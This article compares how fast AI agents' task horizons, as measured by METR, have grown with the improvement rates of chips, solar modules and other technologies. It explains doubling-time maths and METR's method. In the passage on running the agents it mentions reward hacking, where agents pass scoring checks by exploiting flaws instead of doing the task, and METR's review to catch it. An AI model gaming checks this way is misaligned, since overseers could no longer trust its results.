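# How the growth of AI agents' task horizons compares with improvement rates of other technologies

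## The two kinds of rate being compared

An AI agent's task horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%, measured by the time a skilled human needs for the same task. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon of the best agents doubled about every seven months, and recently it has grown faster. Researchers who study technological change have measured how fast computer chips, solar modules, batteries and many other technologies improve, usually as a rate per year. Comparing the growth of the task horizon with those rates requires expressing both in the same form and taking some care about what each one measures.

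### AI agents and the task horizon

An AI agent consists of a model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and returns the result of each action. Given a programming task, an agent can read files, write and run code, and correct its errors over many steps.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed the task horizon as a measure of what such agents can do. They timed skilled people on a set of software tasks, ran agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to find each agent's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Choosing the shell script from a list of four file names takes a person three seconds, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. GPT-2, a 2019 language model, has a horizon of 2 seconds on these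 tasks, and o3, a 2025 model, has one of about 110 minutes. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, measured by how long they take people, rather than how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

The measurements come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It runs mainly on donations and accepts no funding from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models.

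### Moore's law and its generalization

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same proportion in each equal period of time. A familiar example in technology is Moore's law. Gordon Moore, later the head of the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on an integrated circuit would double every two years. At that pace, the number grows 32-fold in ten years and about a thousandfold in twenty. Smaller transistors also work faster, use less power and make each computation cheaper, so people soon applied the law more broadly, for example by saying that computing speed doubles every 18 months.

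Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, recount how the idea then spread beyond chips. Hard drives also turned out to improve exponentially, although their performance depends on physical factors unrelated to transistor density. Other researchers found roughly exponential improvement in products unconnected with computing. The generalized version of Moore's law holds that many technologies improve by a roughly constant percentage a year. This percentage varies greatly between technologies, and for most it is much lower than for computer hardware.

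Improvement rates differ widely among energy technologies. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. Nuclear electricity in the United States has become two or three times more expensive since the first commercial plants. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013, a fall by a factor of about 2,330 after adjusting for inflation. Farmer and Lafond stress that they are comparing coal mining, nuclear power and the manufacture of solar modules as technologies, not the full cost of electricity from each.

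Lists of such rates need a rule for what counts as one technology. *Decomposition and Analysis of Technological domains for better understanding of Technological Structure* (Guo, Park and Magee, 2016) defines a technology domain as a set of artifacts that fulfil one general function using one body of technical knowledge. Its example is batteries, whose function is to store energy. Magee and Christopher Benson had earlier found exponential improvement in 28 domains. The rates matter in practice when domains compete. Because they stay fairly steady, a domain that improves much faster than its rival will almost always overtake it eventually, however far behind it starts.

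Even a fairly steady trend can be quite noisy. Farmer and Lafond model the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, in which each year's value equals the previous year's value plus a constant trend and a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so forecasts become less certain the further ahead they reach. To test how well the trends hold, Farmer and Lafond used the cost histories of 53 technologies to make forecasts from past dates. Long-term trends tended to persist, though some technologies broke from theirs. Over very long spans, the improvement of computers has sped up, and Farmer and Lafond suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less. An improvement rate is therefore an average over a particular period, which should be stated with the rate.

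### Improvement rate, doubling time and yearly factor

Guo and colleagues write the performance q of a technology at time t as

q = q₀ exp(k(t − t₀)),

where q₀ is the performance at a reference time t₀. The constant k is the improvement rate, per year. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

ln q = ln q₀ + k(t − t₀),

which is a straight line with slope k. To estimate k, then, one can plot the logarithm of performance against the date and fit a line. Kwa and colleagues do exactly this with the logarithm of the task horizon and the release dates of the models. A change of units, say from minutes to hours, shifts the whole line up or down and leaves the slope alone. That is why one can write down a rate for human minutes next to a rate for watts per dollar at all: the units of performance drop out, and only "per year" remains.

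Two other ways of stating the same growth follow from the formula. The doubling time T is the time after which q has become 2q₀, so exp(kT) = 2. Taking logarithms gives kT = ln 2 = 0.693, and hence

T = 0.693 / k and k = 0.693 / T,

with T in years. The yearly factor g is the number by which performance multiplies in one year. Putting t − t₀ = 1 into the formula gives

g = exp(k) = 2^(1/T),

and, in the other direction, k = ln g. The yearly increase in percent is 100 × (g − 1).

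Many records of technology give costs, which fall as the technology improves. Farmer and Lafond write cost as p = p₀ exp(μt), where μ is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. Watts per dollar is the reciprocal of dollars per watt, so its improvement rate is k = −μ. The percentage changes, however, differ in size as well as sign. A 10% fall in price raises the quantity a dollar buys by 11%, and a 50% fall raises it by 100%.

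For the task horizon, a doubling time of seven months is 7/12 = 0.583 years. Then k = 0.693 / 0.583 = 1.19 per year, and the yearly factor is exp(1.19), or about 3.3. Counting doublings gives the same answer, since there are 12/7 = 1.71 doublings in a year and 2^1.71 is 3.28, a yearly increase of 228%.

This growth is equivalent to a continuous rate of 119% a year or a yearly increase of 228%. The continuous rate is the speed of growth at a given moment divided by the level at that moment, while the yearly increase is the gain over a whole year divided by the level at the start. Suppose a series of agents has a horizon of 60 minutes on 1 January. The horizon is then growing at 119% of 60 minutes a year, or 71 minutes a year. At that speed, it would reach 131 minutes by the end of December. But the speed rises with the horizon, so after seven months the horizon is 120 minutes and growing at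 143 minutes a year. By the end of the year it has reached 197 minutes, a gain of 137 minutes, which is 228% of the original 60.

The distinction hardly matters for slow technologies, since a continuous rate of 5% produces a yearly increase of 5.1%. The gap is larger for Moore's law, where a continuous rate of 35% produces a yearly increase of 41%. The task horizon grows so fast that its yearly increase is nearly twice its continuous rate, so comparing that increase with other technologies' k values overstates the AI figure by nearly a factor of two.

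The choice of rate also affects any claim that one technology improves so many times as fast as another. If the task horizon doubles every seven months and the number of transistors doubles every two years, as in Moore's law, the ratio of their k values is 3.4 and the ratio of their yearly percentage increases is 5.5. The ratio of percentage increases grows to 9.8 over two years, because compounding favours the faster series more the longer it runs. The ratio of k values is the same over any period, and it means that the task horizon doubles 3.4 times while the number of transistors doubles once. Comparisons between technologies should therefore use k or, equivalently, the doubling time.

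The seven-month figure is rounded from Kwa and colleagues' estimate of 207 days, which has a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days, corresponding to a k between about 1.05 and 1.53. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new measurements on a larger set of tasks and found shorter doubling times of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The table converts these figures and, for scale, three from Farmer and Lafond. Each row starts from one published number, and the other values are calculated from it using the formulas above.

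| Quantity | Source | Doubling time | k (per year) | Yearly factor | Yearly increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules since 1980, watts per dollar | Farmer and Lafond | 6.6 years | 0.11 | 1.11 | 11% |
| Transistors per chip (Moore's law) | Farmer and Lafond | 2 years | 0.35 | 1.41 | 41% |
| Computing speed | Farmer and Lafond | 18 months | 0.46 | 1.59 | 59% |
| Task horizon, 2019–2025 | Kwa and colleagues | 7 months | 1.19 | 3.28 | 228% |
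| Task horizon, models since 2023 | METR | 131 days | 1.93 | 6.9 | 590% |
| Task horizon, models since 2024 | METR | 89 days | 2.84 | 17 | 1,600% |

### The two questions

A rough comparison of two histories suggests that AI agents' task horizons have grown much faster than solar module prices have fallen. The price of solar modules fell by a factor of 2,330 in 57 years, an average k of 0.14. The task horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, a factor of 3,300, in about six years, a k of roughly 1.35. (This is above the fitted trend's 1.19 partly because o3 lies above that trend.) The two changes are similar in size on the formula's logarithmic scale, but the AI agents took about a tenth of the time. Solar modules are only one technology, though, and a fair comparison needs the whole range of rates that researchers have compiled for other technologies, including the fastest.

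It is less clear whether such a comparison means anything. A watt in 1956 is the same as a watt in 2013, so a dollar that buys twice as many watts buys twice as much of the same thing. Farmer and Lafond restricted their forecasts to unit cost, in part because it is comparable across technologies. The task horizon is measured in minutes of human work rather than in cost. Going from 3 minutes to 30 and from 30 minutes to 5 hours both count as tenfold gains, but *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds the first step much easier for AI models than the second. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues more broadly that no existing measure of AI capability has units that represent equal amounts of improvement, and that without such units a claim of exponential improvement has no firm meaning. If that objection holds, the k of 1.19 still correctly describes how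 the horizon grew, but it may not measure how fast the agents improved.

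## Measuring the task horizon and its doubling time

METR calculates the growth rate of the task horizon in two steps. It fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures to estimate its horizon, then fits a line through the horizons of successive agents. Both results depend on which tasks METR chose and how long people took to do them. A change of tasks in January 2026 shortened one of the main doubling times by a fifth.

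### The tasks

Kwa and colleagues drew their 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours, and RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems, each with a working time of eight hours. The team wrote the other 66 tasks for the study and named them software atomic actions (SWAA). These are single steps that take between one and 30 seconds, such as completing a word of code or deciding which team at a company should look into an alert. The early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 fail every task longer than a minute, so without the SWAA tasks the trend could not have begun before 2023. The team ran no models on the SWAA tasks while developing them, so that the models' results could not influence which tasks were chosen.

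Most of the longer tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor. Each task is self-contained and has a clear criterion for success, which a program checks.

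Automatic checking makes the tasks less messy than most real work. None involves cooperating or competing with anyone, and few carry a penalty for a single mistake. Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" features, such as limited resources or a changing environment. The average task had 3.2 of these features and none had more than 8, whereas they estimated that a task like writing a good research paper would have 9 to 15. Agents did worse on the messier tasks than task length alone would predict. But their success rates rose about as fast on the messier tasks as on the less messy ones, which is some evidence that messiness affects the horizon's growth rate less than its length.

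### Timing people

METR calls the people who set the task times baseliners. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. On the HCAST tasks, they work in the same computing environment as the agents, with their screens recorded, and earn bonuses for succeeding and for beating other baseliners' times. METR's own staff timed the SWAA tasks using a web app that stops the clock as soon as the person answers, because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to each attempt, which would make up most of the measured time for a two-second task.

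The original data contain more than 800 attempts by people, which took 2,529 hours in total. Of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If three people take 30, 60 and 240 minutes, the geometric mean is 76 minutes and the ordinary average is 110, because one slow person has less effect on the geometric mean. Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean also predicts the agents' success better, because people's times on a task are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale.

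The length of some tasks was set differently. On RE-Bench, people worked for a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could, so the task length is eight hours. An agent succeeds if it matches the average score of people who spent between seven and nine hours. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, METR had no human baseline to use, so its researchers estimated the length.

The recorded times are probably biased in both directions. Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed. Baseliners' unfamiliarity with the work makes tasks look longer. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real issues from one of METR's own code repositories, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners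 spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

### Running the agents

Agents receive the same instructions as the human participants and generally the same tools. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task. METR now does six independent runs, each with a limit on time and on the amount of text the model can process.

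METR counts every run as either a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, it sets the success threshold at the level of human performance, so a run that falls just short counts as a failure. METR also looks for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Software and people flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers decide whether to rescore them. The whole process typically takes at least one or two weeks per model.

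### From successes to a horizon

Kwa and colleagues assume that an agent's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer. For an agent with horizon h and a task that takes people a time t, they write the probability of success as

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and σ(0) is one half. A task exactly as long as the agent's horizon therefore has a success probability of 50%. The number β sets how steeply the curve falls. The formula is easier to read in terms of odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

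p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β.

If β is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success.

METR fits the only two unknowns, h and β, by choosing the pair that makes the observed results most probable. This means minimizing a sum in which each success adds −ln p and each failure adds −ln(1 − p). A failure where the curve predicts a 90% chance of success adds 2.3 to the sum, and a failure where it predicts 10% adds only 0.1, so surprising results affect the fit most. Some tasks come in families of close variants, and METR weights each task by one over the square root of the size of its family, so nine variants of one problem count as three tasks.

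Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025, can serve as an example. Kwa and colleagues put its horizon at 59 minutes, and its curve crosses 80% at about 15 minutes. These two points are enough to recover β. A probability of 80% corresponds to odds of 4, so

4 = (59 / 15)^β, and β = ln 4 / ln 3.93 = 1.01.

The odds that this agent will complete a task are thus roughly 59 divided by the task's length in minutes, which gives a success probability of 98% for a one-minute task, 33% for a two-hour task and 11% for an eight-hour task. When METR measured the same model on its larger set of tasks, it estimated a horizon of 60 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 32 to 106 minutes, or nearly a factor of two in each direction.

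The logistic curve fits the data fairly well, although success rates jump between the SWAA tasks and the longer HCAST tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compare the logistic curve with alternatives by fitting each to some task families and predicting the results on others. A version with a single β for all agents beats METR's original on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. Predictions improve further when the curve is allowed to bend where human time is a poor guide to difficulty. The bend substantially changes the estimates for agents with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, moving some outside METR's confidence intervals, but the choice of curve makes almost no difference for the strongest agents.

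### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon could mean that an agent can do half of all two-hour tasks or that it has an even chance on each one, and METR says the truth is in between. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third and gets mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian find a similar pattern across 26 models. In 83% of model-task pairs, every run had the same outcome. If the runs were independent and succeeded at the fitted probabilities, that would happen in only about 60% of pairs.

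The two hours are how long the work would take a capable person who is new to the project, such as a recent hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who already knows the code could need much less time. In METR's repository test, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If that ratio held generally, o3's 110-minute horizon would equal roughly 6 to 22 minutes of a maintainer's work. This conversion is very rough because the test covered only a handful of issues. The agents' results on those issues were consistent with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

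The parts of a long task must also depend on one another. METR regards a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical task of several hours is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

An eight-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do a day of anyone's job. Most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that no program can check, and horizons differ greatly between fields. Even on METR's own tasks, an agent with a two-hour horizon has not necessarily overtaken the people who were timed on them. Those people had a horizon of only about 1.5 hours when Kwa and colleagues applied the method to them, although they could be paid for up to eight hours on a task. Kwa and colleagues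 consider this figure artificially low, because the payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

### From horizons to a doubling time

The second calculation fits the line

ln h = a + k × (release date),

where the release date is the day on which the developer publicly announced the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet enters as a single point, at February 2025 and ln 59 = 4.08. Ordinary least squares then picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances from the points. For Kwa and colleagues' data, the slope is 1.22 per year (a doubling time of 207 days), slightly above the 1.19 that follows from the rounded figure of seven months.

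METR estimates each model's horizon without using its release date, so the method does not build in exponential growth. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which rises faster than an exponential.

Kwa and colleagues used a bootstrap to get the confidence interval. They drew task families at random from their data, then tasks within the families and runs within the tasks, and repeated the calculation on the resulting sample. They did this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the doubling times ran from 166 to 240 days. The doubling time is more certain than the horizons of individual models because the errors in those horizons tend to be in the same direction. If a sample contains unusually hard tasks, every model's horizon comes out too short, which lowers the trend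 line without changing its slope much.

Errors in the human times work the same way if they affect all tasks by the same factor. If every recorded time is twice the true one, every horizon is twice as long, but the slope is unchanged. An error that varies with task length does change the slope. Suppose the recorded times are correct for four-minute tasks, but tasks recorded as taking four hours really take eight. An increase in the horizon from the shorter tasks to the longer ones would then be measured as 60-fold, or 5.9 doublings, when it is really 120-fold, or 6.9 doublings. The measured k would be about 14% too low. Excluding failed attempts could cause this kind of error because it shortens the recorded times of long tasks most, and Kwa and colleagues note that they may be underestimating the pace of improvement for this reason.

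"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" also repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of problems from public software projects. The horizon there doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on the paper's own tasks for models released in 2024. The benchmark's times are estimates for an engineer who already knows the code, and they understate how long contractors need, especially for the easiest problems. This made the weaker models' horizons too short, so the later growth looked faster.

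ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much uncertainty in the human completion times affects METR's results by carrying it through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is good evidence that most timing errors have little effect on the estimated growth rate. The analysis could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make long tasks look too short and could change the doubling time.

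### How new tasks changed the trend

For its January 2026 measurements, called Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15 and edited 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The tasks it removed or edited had generally been confusing, easy to reward-hack or wrongly scored. The number of tasks of at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also changed the software it uses to run the tests.

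METR remeasured 14 models, but not GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which would have needed substantial changes to their scaffolds. Any trend that begins in 2019 therefore combines old results for these three with new results for later models. This combined trend has a doubling time of 196 days. The trend on the old tasks alone has the same doubling time, with a 95% interval of 162 to 223 days.

The trend since 2023 changed more. Its doubling time fell from 165 days (interval 129 to 211) to 131 days (interval 107 to 161), so the improvement rate k rose 26%, from 1.53 to 1.93 per year. For models released since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89.

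These changes came from re-estimating the horizons of models already measured as well as from measuring new ones. The new estimates made the trend line steeper by lowering the early points and raising the late ones. The estimated horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and the November 2023 version's fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Among recent models, GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, and Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320.

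Comparing two models shows how the doubling time depends on the set of tasks. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, 986 days later. On the old tasks, the horizon grew from 5.4 to 289 minutes between them, which is 5.7 doublings at 172 days each. On the new tasks, it grew from 3.5 to 320 minutes, which is 6.5 doublings at 151 days each. The full fit shows a larger change because it also includes models released between these two, such as GPT-5.

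In the series starting in 2019, the GPT-4 models fall near the middle of the trend line instead of at its start. Lowering their estimated horizons and raising those of the latest models therefore curves the trend more than it changes its overall slope, which is probably why the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days while the fit became slightly less linear.

METR thinks the new tasks probably have a somewhat different spread of difficulty from the old ones. An agent's horizon depends most on tasks about as long as the horizon. If tasks of a few minutes became harder for agents on average while those of several hours became easier, GPT-4's horizon would fall and GPT-5's would rise, as they did. The new software had little effect. When METR ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and new software, each model's horizon differed by only one to three minutes between the two.

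The new doubling time of 131 days lies just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. That interval describes how much the estimate could vary with an entirely new set of tasks, but the two sets share 155 tasks, so the result is weaker evidence that the estimates agree than it seems. METR considers the new set better overall but accepts that it measures a slightly different quantity. METR had no fixed rule for selecting tasks, so it cannot say exactly which population of tasks either trend describes.

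### The ceiling near 16 hours

To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the agent often fails, and by 2026 it was running out of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that the tasks behind the original calculation had mostly taken people eight hours or less. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its published results in May 2026, it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the 228 tasks.

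The logistic formula shows why. Solving it for the horizon gives

h = t × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

If β = 1 and an agent succeeds on 60% of a group of 16-hour tasks, its odds of success are 1.5 and its estimated horizon is 24 hours. If it succeeds on 70%, the odds are 2.33 and the horizon is 37 hours. With 31 long tasks, ten percentage points is about three tasks. The real fit also uses shorter tasks, but when an agent completes nearly all of them, they provide little information about where its curve will cross 50%.

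Adding long tasks in January had already brought the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 closer to the estimate. It fell from 4.4 times the estimate on the old tasks (1,268 minutes compared with 289) to 2.3 times on the new tasks (729 minutes compared with 320).

However, only 5 of the new set's 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times, compared with 6 of the 14 in the old set. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates. Nguyen and Fithian put the share of all 228 tasks that rely on an expert's estimate at 29%, so estimates are most common among the long tasks that determine the newest models' horizons. Measuring more of these would take a lot of skilled work. Two attempts at each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours, more than all the attempts in the original study combined.

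*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect the software business, follows METR's rule of excluding models with horizons above the 16-hour ceiling from fitted trends. This avoids fitting a line to unreliable points, but it also removes the most capable recent models, so the 228 tasks provide little evidence of how fast the frontier moved during the rest of 2026.

### The November 2026 update

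METR extended its tests in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented evidence on how well public models perform at work that could speed up AI research. The update added tasks estimated to take humans far longer than the original ones, as well as tasks that were more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

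Newsroom America reports a doubling time of four months, or about 122 days, for METR's original plot. This corresponds to a k of 2.08 per year, or eightfold growth per year. Because the figure describes the plot before the update and falls within the 107-to-161-day interval for models since 2023, it is not evidence that growth has sped up since January.

Two of Anthropic's models allow a rough check of the doubling time. On the 228 tasks, the horizon grew from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released 273 days later. That is 2.4 doublings, or one about every 113 days. Both horizons have such wide confidence intervals that two models are not enough to estimate the rate precisely.

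Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement than on coding. Newsroom America reports that models asked to design new tests of AI systems produced none that METR's staff considered useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Choosing a doubling time

The table lists the main estimates.

| Models released | Tasks | Source | Doubling time in days (95% interval) | k per year (95% interval) |
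|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 170 | Kwa and colleagues | 207 (166–240) | 1.22 (1.05–1.53) |
| 2019 to late 2025 | 170 | METR | 196 (162–223) | 1.29 (1.14–1.56) |
| Since 2023 | 170 | METR | 165 (129–211) | 1.53 (1.20–1.96) |
| Since 2023 | 228 | METR | 131 (107–161) | 1.93 (1.57–2.37) |
| Since 2024 | 170 | METR | 109 | 2.32 |
| Since 2024 | 228 | METR | 89 | 2.84 |

The fastest entry, 89 days, is a poor choice for comparison with other technologies because it covers only about two years and METR gives no interval for it. Short periods contain few models, and the estimate can change a great deal depending on which models and tasks are included. For example, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time for 2024 of 104 days in an earlier version of their paper and 143 days in the current one. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimates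 the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and about 135 days for the first eight months of 2025.

The long-run figure has the advantage of covering more than six years, and two sets of tasks gave the same doubling time of 196 days. Like most published rates for other technologies, it is an average over a long period. The early part of the record is its weakness. Only GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 represent the years before 2023, and their horizons depend on single-step tasks that take people seconds. GPT-2 could not run in METR's standard scaffold, so Kwa and colleagues gave it a score of zero on all the longer tasks. They found that this assumption hardly affects the results.

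Reasonable evidence also suggests that the trend has become steeper. The o3 model lay above the long-run line by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and every estimate in the table for recent models gives faster growth than the long-run estimates. Kwa and colleagues suggest that developers may have caused this by training models specifically to carry out long sequences of actions. They think such training is more likely than not to raise the growth rate, but the gains since 2024 could also be a one-time boost that fades once developers have made the easiest improvements.

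The best long-run estimate for comparing AI agents with other technologies is a doubling time of about 200 days, or a k between 1.2 and 1.3. The best-documented recent estimate is 131 days, or a k of 1.93, since it comes from a single set of tasks and has a published interval. A technology with a k between 1.3 and 1.9 would be improving faster than AI agents' long-run rate but slower than their recent one.

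## Measured improvement rates of other technologies

Most of the measured rates that can be compared with the task horizon's growth come from two collections of historical data. One began at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, and records each technology's unit cost over time. The other comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and records performance, such as the energy a battery stores per kilogram. A typical technology's cost halves in about ten years in the first collection, and its performance doubles in about five in the second. A few technologies in each collection take less than two years.

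### Unit costs in the Santa Fe database

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, assembled the Performance Curve Database, which covers 62 technologies, from transistors and solar power to polystyrene and beer. They gathered the data from research articles, government reports and market research. They included a technology only if its functional unit stayed the same throughout the record and they had both its price or cost and the quantity produced for at least ten consecutive years. The series cover 10 to 39 years. The team included every technology it could find that met these conditions, so the sample reflects which industries publish figures.

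This database measures progress as a fall in the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit. This allows very different products to be compared, but ignores changes in what the unit can do. For instance, a transistor in a modern chip performs quite differently from the separate transistors of earlier decades.

Nagy and his co-authors tested which formula best predicts costs. Moore's law, in its general form, is that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, is that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. For every year in each series, the team fitted these and several other formulas to the earlier data by least squares, forecast the later costs and measured the errors. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind. The errors varied about ten times as much between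 technologies as between formulas.

The two laws perform so similarly because production also tends to grow exponentially. Suppose cumulative production grows at a continuous rate g and cost is proportional to production raised to the power −w. Cost then falls exponentially with time, at the rate

k = w × g.

Solar power gives a rough example. Farmer and Lafond report that the world's use of solar energy grew 42.5% a year between 1983 and 2013, a continuous rate of 0.35, while the cost of solar modules fell at a rate of about 0.10. That makes w about 0.28, so each doubling of production cut the cost by about 18%. If production had grown half as fast, Wright's law would imply a k of only 0.05. A high yearly rate of improvement can therefore come from rapid growth in production as well as from a large cost reduction with each doubling.

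Nobody has settled which of the two laws describes the underlying process. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) notes that researchers have tested both laws on about 60 technologies and that both forecast better than several alternatives. The paper predicts that the two laws' forecasts for solar and wind power will diverge once installation slows.

### Rates and volatility for 53 technologies

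Farmer and Lafond took most of their data from the Santa Fe database, added a few series and removed near-duplicates, which left 66 technologies. Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (2023) republishes these series, which run from 1929 to 2013. Farmer and Lafond were interested in technologies that improve, so they applied a statistical test to the yearly changes in each cost and dropped a technology if a series with no real trend would show as large a fall more than 10% of the time. Thirteen technologies failed, including crude oil, refined cane sugar and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose at 0.13 a year.

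The table shows ten of the remaining 53. Doubling time here is how long it takes for a dollar to buy twice as much. Volatility is the standard deviation of the yearly changes in the logarithm of cost. The doubling times and standard errors can be calculated from the other columns.

| Technology | Years of data | k (per year) | Doubling time (years) | Volatility | Standard error of k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
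| DNA sequencing | 13 | 0.84 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Hard disk drives | 20 | 0.58 | 1.2 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Transistors | 38 | 0.50 | 1.4 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 37 | 0.45 | 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Laser diodes | 13 | 0.36 | 1.9 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Polyester fibre | 13 | 0.12 | 5.8 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Solar modules | 34 | 0.10 | 6.9 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Polystyrene | 26 | 0.06 | 12 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
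| Wind turbines (Denmark) | 20 | 0.04 | 17 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Milk (United States) | 79 | 0.02 | 35 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

DNA sequencing and four kinds of electronic hardware improved at rates of 0.36 or more, and the other 48 technologies at 0.12 or less. The median is 0.07, or 0.06 if the 13 rejected technologies are included. It is low largely because 39 of the 53 technologies are chemicals, plastics or metals. Most of the chemical data come from a book the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so they describe the decades before that.

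To get each rate, Farmer and Lafond used their random walk with drift. They estimate the drift μ as the mean of the yearly changes in y, the logarithm of cost. When one adds those changes up, every intermediate value cancels, which leaves

μ = (last y − first y) / (number of yearly changes).

A product whose cost falls from $100 to $37 over ten years has a drift of −0.10. Whether the cost falls steadily or all at once changes only the volatility.

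Nagy and colleagues, the MIT researchers and METR all fit a least-squares line, which uses every data point. Under this model, a cost that rises above the trend is expected to return to it the next year. Under a random walk, the rise is permanent, and the cost resumes falling at the old rate from the new, higher level. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

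Volatility rises with the rate of improvement. Across the 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond fitted the line

volatility = 0.02 + 0.76k,

which accounts for 87% of the variation. By this formula, a technology that improves at 0.10 a year has a typical yearly scatter of about 0.10, and one that improves at 0.50 has a scatter of 0.40. They had no prior reason to expect this. They suggest that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations.

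The highest rates in the table are therefore the least certain. In the random-walk model, the standard error of k is the volatility divided by the square root of the number of yearly changes. For solar modules it is 0.15/√33, or 0.026, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.05 to 0.15. For DNA sequencing it is 0.83/√12, or 0.24, which gives an interval of 0.31 to 1.37. Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they assume that each year's shock is independent of the last. Farmer and Lafond found that good years tend to follow good years, and bad years tend to follow bad ones.

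### Building a figure of merit

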